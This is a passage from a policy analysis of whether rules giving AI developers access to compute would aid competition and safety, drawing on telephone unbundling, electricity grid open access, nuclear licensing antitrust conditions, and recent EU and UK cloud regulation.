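The best-known evidence that it did is Grajek and Röller's *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries* (2012). They used the accounts of more than 70 telephone companies in 20 European countries from 1997 to 2006, and measured investment by changes in the value of each company's physical assets. They scored each country's rules by averaging five yes-or-no measures, such as whether it required unbundling. Scores in western Europe rose by about half the length of the scale between 1997 and 2002.

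Grajek and Röller estimate that a change of that size would eventually reduce incumbents' infrastructure by 47% and raise entrants' combined infrastructure by 96%. Because incumbents were about five times as big as all the entrants together, the net loss across the EU would be €16.4 billion, almost 23% of the total.

That figure is probably much too high even if the model is right. The model uses logarithms, and Grajek and Röller treat changes in them as percentage changes, which is accurate only when the changes are small. A fall of 0.47 in the logarithm is a drop of about 37%, and a rise of 0.96 is an increase of 161%. With those percentages and the same average company sizes, the net loss is about €3.4 billion.

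The result also depends on a statistical correction. Grajek and Röller found that regulators tended to tighten the rules after incumbents had invested, so a simple comparison can hide a harmful effect of regulation. Without correcting for this, they found that regulation had no significant effect on anyone's investment. The correction makes sense, but it relies on factors such as neighboring countries' rules and governments' attitudes to European integration to isolate the part of regulation that investment didn't cause. Grajek and Röller disclosed in a 2011 presentation that Deutsche Telekom, Germany's incumbent, had initiated and supported the study.

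Chang, Koski and Majumdar reached the opposite conclusion in 2003. According to Grajek and Röller, their study found that low lease prices encouraged incumbents to invest. It looked at prices instead of legal duties and measured infrastructure by transmission lines instead of accounting values, which may explain part of the disagreement. Either result is plausible, because an incumbent earns less from a network it has to share but may also hurry to upgrade before an entrant does. Grajek and Röller found some support for the second effect, since incumbents invested more when entrants did, though not enough to make up for the loss.

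### A step toward a network, or a substitute for one

Supporters of sharing often rely on the "ladder of investment", an idea associated with Martin Cave and Ingo Vogelsang. An entrant first leases lines at a low price, which lets it win customers and learn the business. The regulator then raises the lease price, and the entrant builds its own network because it now has enough customers to pay for one.

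Skeptics think an entrant has little reason to risk building its own lines while leasing stays cheap. If demand turns out to be weak, it can hand the leased line back, and the incumbent bears the loss.

In Britain, entrants moved from reselling BT's connections to installing their own equipment, but hardly anyone built new lines to homes in that period. Grajek and Röller found that easier access increased entrants' total investment but reduced the amount each one invested, which suggests that more companies entered the market.

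America's retreat is a rough test of the skeptics' view. If cheap leases had been holding entrants back, entrants should have started building once they lost the platform. Instead, excluding cable, the number of lines they owned fell from 4.1 million in June 2004 to 3.3 million at the end of 2007. Mergers explain some of the drop, but entrants did not rush to build. For most of them, leasing seems to have been neither a step toward building a network nor a substitute for it, because they were never going to run wires to millions of homes.

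### What carries over to compute

A cloud company that rents chips to competing developers is in much the same position as BT was before 2005, and a regulator would have to watch its prices, delivery times and service. The British speed data suggest that companies leasing lines do better when they control the equipment. Anthropic's dedicated data centers are like unbundled lines in that respect, while a hyperscaler's shared cloud is closer to bit-stream resale.

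A compute owner could also separate its data centers from its AI lab, as BT separated Openreach from its retail business. If Google did this, its data center division would have to rent to DeepMind and Anthropic on the same terms. Openreach's job was easier because when a household left BT for a competitor, the competitor used the same line and nobody else lost service. Only one developer at a time can use a chip, so equal terms don't determine who gets it in a shortage.

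The same difference affects the price rules. At a TELRIC price, developers would want more chips than were available, so the regulator would have to ration them. Efficient component pricing would include whatever another tenant would have paid, so in a shortage the price would be at or above the market price, and a developer would gain little from a right to buy.

The strongest reason to make telephone companies share their copper lines was that nobody could sensibly duplicate them, which isn't true of AI chips. Under the appeals court's reading of the 1996 Act, a regulator would struggle to show that any one company's data centers resembled a natural monopoly.

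Chips lose value much faster than copper, which makes their cost harder to regulate. Suppose a chip costs $40,000 and lasts five years, and each year's new chips cost the same but are 1.6 times as fast as the previous year's. The chip's rental value would then fall by 37.5% a year. Ignoring interest and electricity, it would have to earn about $16,600 in its first year and only $2,500 in its fifth to pay for itself. A regulator that spread the cost evenly would set the rent at $8,000 every year, which is far too low for new chips and too high for old ones. The FCC let state regulators allow for faster depreciation, so TELRIC could in principle account for this. But rents for existing chips rose early in 2026, so the market doesn't follow a faster schedule either.

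Setting the wrong lease price would also do more damage with AI chips than it did with copper lines. Phone companies had laid most of their copper before anyone made them share it, so a bad rule mainly affected upgrades. The stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of them were less than a year old by year's end. If owners expected to have to lease new chips too cheaply, they could cut their orders, and the shortage would get worse within months. American regulators had a similar worry about broadband, and in 2003 they stopped requiring incumbents to share their new networks.

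The telephone rules also had time to go wrong and change. Almost nine years passed between the 1996 Act and the end of the platform, and before that period was over, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute called it a "litigation nightmare." The Supreme Court first ruled on the rules after three years. At the recent pace of improvement in AI chips, a chip bought when a similar law passed would, three years later, do about a quarter of the work of a new one.

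## What happened when power companies had to open their grids?

Unlike telephone lines, high-voltage power lines are often scarce in the way AI chips are. Many companies send electricity over the same wires, and when a line is full, carrying one company's power means turning away another's. To open the American grid to competitors, regulators had to decide who gets scarce capacity, as they would have to with compute.

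For most of the twentieth century, a typical American utility owned power plants, high-voltage transmission lines and local wires, and had a monopoly over the customers in its territory. A town with its own local network could buy electricity from farther away only if the utility agreed to carry it, a service called wheeling. The utility Otter Tail refused, which led to its defeat in the Supreme Court in 1973.

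### From guaranteed buyers to open lines

Congress first guaranteed independent power producers a buyer in the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 (PURPA). The act required utilities to buy power from small renewable plants and from factories that produced electricity along with heat, for what it would otherwise have cost the utilities to generate or buy the same power. In practice the buyer was usually the local utility, because producers had no general right to use its lines to reach anyone else.

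The Energy Policy Act of 1992 let independent generators ask the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, to order a utility to carry their power. FERC had to consider each request separately, and a buyer might not wait for the outcome.

Order 888, or FERC's *Promoting Wholesale Competition Through Open Access Non-discriminatory Transmission Services by Public Utilities* (1996), replaced individual orders with a general rule. Every utility under FERC's jurisdiction that owned, controlled or operated interstate transmission lines had to publish a tariff open to all, with minimum terms of service. It also had to use that tariff for its own wholesale sales, so it paid the same price to use the lines as its rivals. A companion rule made utilities post their spare capacity online and separate the employees who ran the lines from those who sold power.

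FERC called this functional unbundling. It was weaker than Britain's later separation of Openreach from BT because the two groups of employees still worked for the same managers. The order also let utilities recover "stranded costs", the investments they had made for customers who could now leave.

### Who calculates the spare capacity?

Equal prices didn't guarantee equal access, because the utility still calculated how much room its lines had. The basic formula is

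spare capacity = total capacity − existing commitments − safety margins.

Each term involves judgment. The total depends on assumptions about weather and equipment failures, and the commitments include the utility's forecast of its own customers' needs. The table shows two calculations for an imaginary line.

| | Ordinary estimate | Estimate that favors the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Total capacity | 1,000 megawatts | 950 megawatts |
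| Existing commitments | 750 megawatts | 800 megawatts |
| Safety margins | 100 megawatts | 150 megawatts |
| Spare capacity | 150 megawatts | 0 megawatts |

Three adjustments of 50 megawatts each, all easy to defend, use up all the spare capacity. A cloud company could do much the same by overestimating its own lab's future demand for chips.

Utilities could also delay rivals' requests for capacity. Each request had to wait in a queue while the utility studied it, and the rival could lose its sale in the meantime. Congestion and real engineering problems also cause delays, so FERC had trouble proving discrimination in any one case. By 1999 it had concluded that functional unbundling hadn't solved the problem.

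FERC responded in December 1999 with Order 2000, which encouraged but did not require utilities to hand control of their lines to independent regional operators. The utilities kept ownership and collected the revenue, but an operator that had no electricity to sell decided who could use the lines. Independent operators now serve about two-thirds of American electricity demand, while most of the Southeast and much of the West still have traditional utilities.

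In those places FERC had to tighten its rules instead. *Preventing Undue Discrimination and Preference in Transmission Service* (2006) proposed changes to how utilities calculated spare capacity and handled queues, and FERC issued the final version, Order 890, in 2007. FERC acknowledged that flaws in the original tariff had undermined its main purpose for ten years. Utilities now had to calculate spare capacity by consistent, published methods, let customers take part in planning new lines, and face penalties if they were repeatedly late with their studies.

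Independent operators have queues too. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical power plant completed in 2023 had first asked to connect about five years earlier. An operator that sells no power has no reason to favor any plant, but its independence doesn't add grid capacity.

### What competition did to costs

*Do Markets Reduce Costs?* (Fabrizio, Rose and Wolfram, 2007) examined how efficiently individual fossil-fuel plants ran between 1981 and 1999. It compared privately owned plants in states that restructured their electricity markets with private plants in other states and with publicly owned plants, which faced little competition. The private plants in restructuring states reduced their spending on labor and other non-fuel operations by 3% to 5% more than private plants elsewhere. Publicly owned plants improved the least.

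The saving was modest because fuel makes up most of a fossil-fuel plant's running cost. If fuel is three-quarters of the total, a 5% cut in everything else saves a little over 1%. The data end just as competition was beginning, so Fabrizio and colleagues mostly measured how owners prepared for it.

Cicala (2022), in *Imperfect Markets versus Imperfect Regulation in US Electricity Generation*, looked at which power plants ran each hour. In a traditional system, a utility's engineers mostly choose among their own plants, whereas in a market, an operator takes offers from many companies and runs the cheapest plants first, as far as the transmission lines allow. Areas switched to markets at different times between 1999 and 2012, so Cicala could compare cost changes in areas that had switched with those in areas that hadn't yet.

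Cicala found that markets reduced the cost of generating electricity by 5%. Areas traded 25% more power with each other, and the savings from that trade rose by 55%. The cost of running expensive plants while cheaper ones sat idle fell by 16%. Order 888 had already opened the grid in most of the country before these markets began, so the 5% is roughly what market-based dispatch added to open access. Utilities had been legally free to trade over each other's lines for years but had left many profitable trades undone. Cicala measured production costs, not customers' bills, so the study doesn't show who kept the savings.

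### California, 2000–2001

California opened its electricity market in 1998 with an independent grid operator and a separate power exchange. The big private utilities sold most of their gas-fired plants and then had to buy power mainly at short-term prices, while the state froze what most of their customers paid. In 2000, dry weather cut hydroelectric output, natural gas became expensive, and supplies ran short. By December the wholesale price was more than ten times its level a year earlier.

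In a shortage, a large generator can make more money by switching plants off. Suppose a company has 2,000 megawatts that cost $30 a megawatt-hour to run, and the price is $50. It earns $40,000 an hour. If shutting down 200 megawatts raises the price to $150, it earns 1,800 × $120, or $216,000. The economists Severin Borenstein, James Bushnell and Frank Wolak estimated in 2002 that California's wholesale spending on electricity rose from $2.04 billion in the summer of 1999 to $8.98 billion in the summer of 2000. They attributed 59% of the increase to market power.

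Some traders also exploited the rules for sharing the lines. In a scheme known inside the energy company Enron as "Death Star", traders scheduled power in a loop that appeared to relieve a crowded line. They were paid for relieving it even though they didn't add or remove any electricity.

Rolling blackouts hit California in early 2001. Pacific Gas and Electric, one of the state's largest utilities, filed for bankruptcy that April, unable to recover the cost of the power it was buying. Prices fell after the state signed long-term contracts and FERC imposed price limits across the West in June. Several other states halted their plans to restructure.

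Open access to the grid didn't prevent any of this, because the trouble came from a shortage of electricity. If a few companies held most of the spare AI chips, a guaranteed right to rent them would likewise be worth little without some limit on the price. AI developers are less exposed to high prices than California's utilities were, since they buy much of their compute under multi-year contracts. Short-term compute can still be expensive, and Anthropic's cost $5.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

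### An antitrust review inside a safety license

The closest American precedent for combining access rules with safety regulation is the licensing of nuclear power plants. The government had developed much of the technology at taxpayers' expense, and Congress worried that only the largest utilities could afford to use it, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Kansas Gas and Electric Company, et al. (Wolf Creek Generating Station)* (1999). (The commission took over licensing from the Atomic Energy Commission in 1975.) A small utility would need both a share of a plant's output and the use of the large utility's lines to carry the power to its own area.

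From 1970, the commission had to send license applications for commercial plants to the Attorney General for advice, then decide whether the licensed activities "would create or maintain a situation inconsistent with the antitrust laws". If they would, it could refuse the license or attach conditions to it, even without finding an actual violation.

For example, Toledo Edison and the Cleveland Electric Illuminating Company (CEI) applied in 1969 to build the Davis-Besse plant on Lake Erie in Ohio. The City of Cleveland, whose own electric system competed with CEI, asked for an antitrust hearing in July 1971. The commission had issued a permit subject to the review, so construction went ahead in the meantime. The hearing eventually covered four more proposed reactors and produced 13,000 pages of testimony.

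The NRC's *Initial Decision (Antitrust)* (1977) found that the two companies belonged to a pool of five neighboring utilities that controlled over 90% of generation and transmission in their region. They shared reserves and emergency power, planned new plants together and mostly avoided competing with each other. With minor exceptions, they refused smaller rivals the same benefits, and they wouldn't carry outside power to them. The NRC's licensing board rejected the companies' offer to sell rivals power on restrictive terms, comparing it to "delivering these entities into the hands of their adversaries".

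The board attached ten conditions to the licenses. The most important ones required the companies to:

- connect their networks to any other electric system in the area that asked, and carry its power when the lines had room;
- admit any system of at least 10 megawatts to the pool;
- offer smaller systems up to 10% of each reactor's capacity, which was about 91 megawatts at Davis-Besse 1, and 20% of any reactor they applied to build in the next 25 years.

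The conditions included a rule for shortages, which a promise of equal terms alone would not cover. The companies couldn't reduce service to outsiders until they had cut pool members' allocations by at least 5%. If members use 800 megawatts of a line, outsiders use 100, and the line's capacity falls from 900 to 860, members lose 40 and outsiders lose nothing. Everyone shares any further cut in proportion. A regulator could write the same rule for chip shortages.

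The board also limited how far the companies could use safety as a reason to refuse. Companies could take necessary precautions when connecting a rival, but any resulting limits on who could own the connecting equipment had to be "the least necessary to achieve reasonable safety practices".

### What the safety regulator made of the job

An appeal board largely upheld the conditions in 1979, and the owners dropped their court case in October 1980, more than nine years after Cleveland's petition. Enforcement was slow too. In January 1978 Cleveland complained that CEI still wasn't offering to carry its power on proper terms. The NRC issued a violation notice that June, then held two meetings that failed to settle the matter (NRC, 1979). FERC was examining the same terms, but its judge noted that FERC couldn't enforce an NRC license. The NRC finally changed the license in June 1979 to make CEI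 revise its terms.

The Justice Department wanted a fine, but the NRC's commissioners voted three to two against one. When Cleveland asked them to reconsider, the agency's chairman, Palladino (1984), replied that the commissioners could find no economic harm to the city from the violation.

Nuclear power turned out to be expensive, and the owners later tried to have the conditions suspended, arguing that a reactor therefore gave them no competitive advantage. The NRC refused, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in *City of Cleveland v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1995). The reactors still added to the companies' capacity and reliability, and the lines built with them strengthened the companies' control over what rivals could buy. Cleveland filed another complaint about CEI in January 1996.

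In its 1999 Wolf Creek decision, the NRC stopped reviewing competition when licenses changed hands. It said that FERC and the antitrust agencies already did most of this work, and that the reviews were "not a sensible use of our limited resources", which it needed for protecting public health and safety. In a brief filed before the decision, WML Associates had argued that the license conditions saved small utilities millions of dollars without delaying any construction permit or operating license.

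Congress ended the antitrust reviews for new plants in 2005. By then the reviews had led to antitrust conditions in about a quarter of existing operating licenses, and those conditions stayed in force, according to *Standard Review Plan on Transfer and Amendment of Antitrust License Conditions* (Hom and Pittiglio, 2007).

This record shows that a safety agency can open up access and still license plants. It doesn't show that access improved safety, which the Davis-Besse conditions weren't designed to do. In 2002, workers at the plant found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC proposed a $5.45 million fine over the corrosion, though it had declined to fine CEI over access. The corrosion was much more dangerous, but the difference is consistent with the NRC treating competition as a side task.

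The small utilities also received electricity, not control of a reactor, so the NRC did not need to check whether they could run one safely. A developer that rents AI chips decides what to do with them, so a right to compute would be closer to a right to operate the reactor than to a right to buy its power.

### Standards for every user of the grid

The grid has its own safety rules, which apply to everyone connected to it but were voluntary for decades. On August 14, 2003, high-voltage lines in northern Ohio sagged into overgrown trees and shut down, while a software fault kept control room operators from noticing. The failures spread, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. FirstEnergy, which had absorbed CEI and Toledo Edison, owned the lines, and investigators found that it had broken several of the voluntary rules.

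The 2005 law that ended the nuclear antitrust reviews also made grid reliability standards compulsory. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry-funded body, writes the standards, and FERC approves them. The first standards became enforceable in June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. They cover things like trimming trees near lines, training control-room staff, protecting computers from attack, and planning for the grid to survive the loss of any single major line or plant.

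These standards bind the owners, operators and users of the high-voltage grid, including utilities that own both lines and power plants, though many apply only to companies above a certain size. A grid owner can insist that a rival's plant meet them before it connects, but the owner has to meet them too. That makes it harder to use safety as an excuse for keeping competitors out. The industry still has a lot of influence over the standards, because companies vote on drafts, and FERC can reject a standard or order a new one but can't write it.

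The standards also benefit from quick feedback. A plant that trips offline disturbs its neighbors within seconds, and investigators can reconstruct what happened from recordings across the grid. Training an AI model without proper safety testing doesn't affect the data center or its other tenants, so neither the owner nor a regulator would detect the problem from the equipment.

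## Would a right of access to compute make AI safer?

A careless AI developer could use rented chips for months before anyone noticed the problem, whereas a power plant that breaks the grid's rules would be noticed sooner. A law that gave developers a right to compute would therefore have to specify who gets chips and what conditions, if any, they must meet.

Law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, make the fullest case for opening access to cloud computing. They would treat computing capacity as a commodity like electricity and regulate it with rules set in advance, because antitrust suits begin only after harm occurs. They propose equal terms for every customer, separation of the cloud from the businesses that run on it, and publicly owned alternatives. Lawmakers could also reserve part of each data center for smaller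 developers, or limit access to developers that accept safety duties.

| Rule | Who sets the price | Who gets chips when they run out | How favoritism would come to light | Effect on the number of racers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal terms | The owner, at one published rate | Everyone, by the same queue or formula | Audits comparing the owner's lab with its tenants | Small, since newcomers still have to pay |
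| Separation | A cloud company with no models | Usually the highest bidder | The cloud has no lab to favor, but may favor big customers | Up or down, depending on what happens to the in-house labs |
| Reserved share | A regulator | Qualifying developers first, within the reserve | A public list of who got the chips | Small, unless the reserve is huge |
| Safety conditions | Whoever sets it under the access rule they are attached to | Developers that pass | Appeals by developers that fail | Smaller than under open access |
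| Public compute | The government, often at no charge | Projects that a committee picks | Published awards | Almost none at today's size |

### Equal terms for rivals and in-house teams

Under an equal-terms rule, Google could keep both its cloud and Gemini but would have to treat Anthropic as it treats its own lab. Narechania and Sitaraman want cloud companies to serve all customers and publish uniform prices, as railroads and telephone companies once had to. Without the price rule, a cloud owner could obey the access rule and still charge a rival lab so much that the lab could not survive.

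But a published price constrains Google's lab less than it constrains Anthropic. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, Anthropic pays Google $3, while Google's lab only moves $3 from one part of Google to another. When Google uses a chip itself, it gives up the rent an outside customer would have paid, and it may willingly lose that rent if doing so weakens a rival. So the rule has to cover the quantity of compute sold as well as its price.

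Suppose 100,000 chips are available. Google's lab asks for 60,000 and three outside developers ask for 40,000 each. If a regulator cuts every request in proportion, the lab gets about 33,000 and each outsider about 22,000. But an outsider that doubles its request to 80,000 gets about 36,000, so every developer has a reason to exaggerate. The regulator could make developers pay for the chips they request, which would discourage exaggeration but favor the developers with the most money.

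To spot favoritism, a regulator would need the owner's records of how long each customer waited, which generation of chip it got and how often its jobs failed. Narechania and Sitaraman accept that this is hard to police, partly because the businesses best placed to complain depend on the platform they would be reporting.

Uniform prices would also end the private discounts that the FTC found. Small developers would gain, but Anthropic might lose, because it can use its size to bargain. The rule would help safety mainly by protecting a cautious developer that rents compute from a supplier that competes for its customers. That developer would still face compute bills that push it to grow quickly.

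In an earlier policy brief, *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Sitaraman and Narechania (2023) suggest that chip designers and manufacturers should also have to serve customers equally while chips are scarce. Such a rule could matter more than one for clouds, since Nvidia and TSMC each face less competition than any cloud company does.

### Separating the cloud from the models

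Separating compute providers from model developers would be a blunter remedy than a right of access. Congress tried separation on the railroads in the Hepburn Act of 1906, which barred them from carrying goods from companies in which they had a stake, with one commodity exempt. A railroad that owned a coal mine had a reason to delay other mines' coal. The Supreme Court weakened the law three years later by ruling that merely owning shares in a coal company didn't trigger the ban.

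Narechania and Sitaraman like separation because it is easy to enforce. A regulator only has to check whether a company is in the forbidden business, not study its queues or prices. A cloud company with no models of its own also has no reason to squeeze model developers, since it gains nothing when they lose customers. Narechania and Sitaraman would still add equal-terms rules, because a separated cloud company could pick its customers or overcharge some of them. They would let chips and cloud stay together if regulators found that combination useful, so Google's TPUs could stay with Google Cloud.

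A strict version would bar Google from training Gemini in its own data centers. If shareholdings counted, Amazon and Google also couldn't serve Anthropic unless they sold their stakes of about 15% and 14%. Google DeepMind would have to rent its compute. At $2 to $3 an hour each, the 1.58 million H100-equivalents it probably had at the end of 2025 would cost $28 billion to $42 billion a year. It would then need fast-growing revenue to pay for them, much as Anthropic does, and that wouldn't obviously make it more careful.

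Separation does have one safety benefit, which its supporters rarely mention because they are thinking about competition. A regulator could check DeepMind's report of its training runs against its supplier's bills. The return of the double markup would also slow everyone down a bit.

The number of labs in the race would stay the same if Google, Amazon and Microsoft spun theirs off, but it would fall if they decided the cloud was the better business and shut the labs.

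### What a 10% reserve would buy

If a law required the owner of a data center with 200,000 H100s to set aside a tenth of them for smaller developers, those 20,000 chips would rent for $350 million to $530 million a year at $2 to $3 per chip-hour.

The obvious tests of who counts as a smaller developer give odd results. A rule against developers in which a compute owner holds more than 10% would exclude Anthropic. So would a revenue limit of $500 million, the figure California uses in SB 53. Safe Superintelligence would pass the revenue test, since it had no product at the end of 2025. But the $3 billion it has raised would pay for the entire reserve for six to nine years, so it hardly needs reserved compute. University groups, small startups and nonprofits that test other companies' models would benefit most.

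The table uses the same 40% utilization as before.

| | One tenant with all 20,000 chips | Ten tenants with 2,000 chips each |
|---|---|---|
| Time to train a model with 10^25 operations | Two weeks | Five months |
| Time to train a model with 10^26 operations | Five months | Four years |
| Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025, as a multiple of each tenant's | 60 | 600 |

Even the single tenant would be far behind. If its number of chips and the efficiency of everybody's training methods each tripled every year, it would take about 22 months to match what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. But the reserve would triple only if the data center did. With a fixed 20,000 chips and only the methods improving, it would take almost four years.

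Open-weight developers have stayed closer to the leaders than this arithmetic implies, so a talented tenant might be only six months to a year behind. But it would get that close largely by copying, which would leave it in a weak position to set safety standards.

The five hyperscalers owned roughly 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so reserving a tenth of each company's chips would set aside 1.4 million, more than Anthropic had at the time. If a regulator gave the whole reserve to one developer, it would put another contender at the frontier. If the reserve were split among 100 developers, each would get 14,000, and none would be close to the frontier.

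A share of compute too small to add a racer is also too small to give a careful newcomer any influence over the leaders. A share large enough to give it that influence adds a racer, which in Gan's model makes a catastrophe more likely unless the newcomer's influence offsets the danger.

A small reserve of compute can still help outsiders check the leaders' work. Studying an open-weight model that is four months behind the frontier, or running thousands of tests on a released model, takes far fewer chips than training a competing one.

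### Publicly owned compute

Governments already run something like the small reserve. Britain's AI Research Resource gives researchers time on public supercomputers. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips. Germany's JUPITER, which the EU helped pay for, has about 24,000. These chips are comparable to H100s, so Isambard-AI has about 0.5% of the computing power Anthropic had at the end of 2025, and JUPITER has about 2%. The EU also plans several "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. Each would have 8% of that Anthropic total or somewhat more, depending on the chip.

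CalCompute, California's public cluster, is still being planned. Under SB 53, the law that created it, a consortium is due to report on a design by January 2027, and the project depends on the legislature for funding.

The American version is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which a federal task force proposed in January 2023 with a budget of $2.6 billion over six years. That is about $430 million a year, an amount Anthropic now spends on compute in four days. The government started a pilot in 2024 that combines federal supercomputers with capacity donated by companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft.

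Narechania and Sitaraman worried that if the government buys capacity from the big clouds, it will strengthen the companies it is supposed to provide an alternative to, and that researchers could lose out if prices rise. They would prefer publicly owned machines, or a cooperative cloud that universities, nonprofits and government agencies own and run together for research into safe uses of AI. They expect a public option to increase competition only marginally.

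Public supercomputers are free or cheap to use, and when demand exceeds capacity, a committee ranks the applications. If the committee publishes its awards, favoritism would be easier to see than in a private cloud, but governments also have favorites. After Washington's treatment of Anthropic in 2026, a lab that relied on a federal supercomputer might hesitate to publish a finding that embarrassed the administration.

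At their current size, these projects don't add competitors to the AI race. They would contribute to safety by letting people without a stake in a model examine it, and the 5,448 chips in Bristol are a lot for that purpose.

### The case for leaving the cloud alone

Narechania and Sitaraman argue that the structure of the AI industry is stable enough to regulate, even though the technology changes quickly. The GWU Competition Lab's *The Regulation of the Cloud Market in the UK* stresses that AI has brought huge new investments and greatly changed the cloud market since British regulators first looked at it.

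Changes in the cloud market since 2023 partly support the skeptics. That year, Sitaraman and Narechania described a market dominated by Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Anthropic and OpenAI have since added several other suppliers, but some of the newer ones are struggling to borrow and may not last.

Cheap training also complicates compute regulation. Sitaraman notes in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* that the Chinese developer DeepSeek matched or beat American companies with a fraction of their resources. A right of access to compute becomes less valuable the more often this happens.

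Forced access could also reduce investment. If the owner of those 200,000 chips had to rent out its 10% reserve at half the market price, it would lose 5% of its revenue. With a normal profit of 20% of revenue, that is a quarter of its profit, which would make building the next data center much less attractive. At the full market price the owner loses little, but the tenants gain only a place in the queue. As with telephone lines, the regulator has to choose a price before it knows what the chips will be worth.

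### Brussels makes Amazon and Microsoft gatekeepers

The EU has taken the biggest legal step so far, under its Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets fixed duties for "gatekeepers", large platforms that stand between businesses and their customers. A company normally becomes a gatekeeper when it passes certain size thresholds, including 45 million monthly users in the EU. Cloud services had not been covered because they sell mostly through contracts with businesses and their individual users are hard to count, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Kirkwood's *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud* (2026).

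The Commission can also designate a company as a gatekeeper after an investigation, and in November 2025 it opened investigations into Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft's Azure. On June 25, 2026, it announced its preliminary view that both should be designated (European Commission, *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). It pointed to high switching costs and many years of market leadership. It also said that AI tools and partnerships had become "a decisive factor in cloud procurement", and that the two clouds seemed to keep much of the extra demand that AI creates.

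The European Commission finalized its designation of Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services on December 8, 2026 (*Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*). The companies have six months to comply, and Kirkwood puts the maximum fine at 10% of worldwide annual revenue. *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Amazon will challenge the decision in court and that Microsoft complained that Google Cloud was left out.

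Microsoft has a point, at least about AI. Google owns more AI compute than anyone and runs a leading lab on it, but it is third in the cloud market, with about 14% worldwide against 28% for AWS and 21% for Azure. Those shares measure sales to customers and leave out the chips Google keeps for Gemini, so the most integrated company looks like the smallest of the three.

The DMA's duties do little to help a developer get chips. Kirkwood identifies two that apply fairly directly to the cloud. Gatekeepers can't restrict users from switching between software services that run on the platform, and they must let users move their data out continuously and in real time. Few of the other duties fit the cloud well. The DMA requires fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access only for app stores, search engines and social networks, so a developer that Azure turned away couldn't use that duty.

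Another duty that may matter to frontier developers bars a gatekeeper from using its business customers' non-public data to compete with them. According to the FTC, at least one American cloud company planned to train its own models on its AI partner's outputs, and the rule appears to cover this. It would be the first general protection for tenants against this kind of squeeze, which is the hardest to prevent by contract.

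In a third investigation, which is still open, the Commission is examining whether the DMA's duties suit the cloud, and it can use the results to update them. If European officials want to add a rule about access to AI chips, they would probably start with this investigation.

### Britain settles for promises

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated the cloud market for longer but took weaker action. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) found that AWS and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of the market for basic cloud infrastructure and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider in a year. It recommended that the CMA's board prioritize investigations into whether to give both companies "strategic market status", which would let the agency impose tailored rules on them.

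The CMA also documented something very like a margin squeeze. Microsoft sells software such as Windows Server to rival clouds, which need it to serve their own customers. For some products, Amazon and Google could pay Microsoft more than Microsoft charged certain customers of its own cloud. The CMA concluded that this weakened both rivals. The input was software rather than compute, but the case shows an integrated cloud company treating competitors worse than itself while continuing to sell to them.

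The CMA largely set AI chips aside because it said that renting them was not a substitute for ordinary cloud services and that the customers were a small number of companies, mostly AI developers. The GWU Competition Lab's piece criticizes that choice for overlooking how AI has reshaped the market. The CMA's reasoning is reasonable if the aim is to help a hospital or a bank choose a cloud, but it leaves out the customers who matter most to the AI race. The CMA also said that AI had yet to change cloud competition materially. Eleven months later, the European Commission called AI decisive for customers' choices.

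In March 2026 the board decided not to open the two cloud investigations. According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software through the UK digital markets competition* (2026), Amazon and Microsoft had offered to drop the fees for moving data out when a British customer switches provider, cut those fees for customers that use several clouds, and connect their data centers directly to each other's and to Google's. The board opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software instead, and kept the option of using its formal powers over the cloud later.

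The law firm Steptoe welcomed the CMA's move from "ball-breaker to deal-maker" in its commentary *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments to address cloud market*. According to Kirkwood (2026), in *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules*, the nonprofit Balanced Economy objected that voluntary commitments tend to be too general and hard to enforce. The CMA's chair, a former Amazon executive, took no part in the decision.

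In October the agency found that the companies had lowered the fees but could do more. In November it asked for further evidence on two technical barriers, according to the CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026).

None of this would help a frontier developer much. Amazon's list price for moving large volumes of data out of its cloud is about 5 cents a gigabyte. At that price, moving 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes) costs $500,000, which Anthropic spends on compute in about seven minutes. Anthropic stays with a supplier because chips are scarce elsewhere and its contracts run for years. The CMA examined agreements that commit customers to a level of spending and concluded that these agreements don't harm competition in their current form.

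### Who writes the safety conditions?

The strongest objection to a plain right of access is that cloud providers would have to serve a developer that skips its safety tests on the same terms as one that runs them, much as a utility supplies electricity without asking how customers use it. The careless developer would probably use the chips to move faster. Better price rules wouldn't solve this problem.

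Sitaraman and Narechania give a partial answer in their brief, where they suggest licensing some models before release and making cloud companies check their customers, as banks do. In their longer article, they note that requiring licenses for all users of a cloud or a model could raise barriers to entry.

Conditions on access to compute would burden small developers more than large ones. Suppose that meeting them costs $5 million a year in staff, testing and audits for a developer of any size. A startup renting 2,000 H100s at $2.50 an hour spends $44 million a year, so the conditions add 11% to its bill. For Anthropic, they add about a hundredth of a percent. A leading developer could sincerely support such a rule and still benefit from the burden it puts on smaller competitors. Limiting the heavy duties to large training runs would remove most of that burden. A startup with 2,000 H100s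 would need five months to reach even 10^25 operations, so most small developers would only have to prove their identity.

Deciding who writes the conditions is harder. If the supplier writes them, it could restrict a competitor's compute and claim safety as the reason. Musk's claimed right to take back Anthropic's chips shows how that might look. If the government writes them, they may have nothing to do with safety. If the Pentagon had controlled access to compute, it could have made Anthropic drop its limits on military use to get it. If the leading developers write the conditions together, they would be deciding which companies can compete with them.

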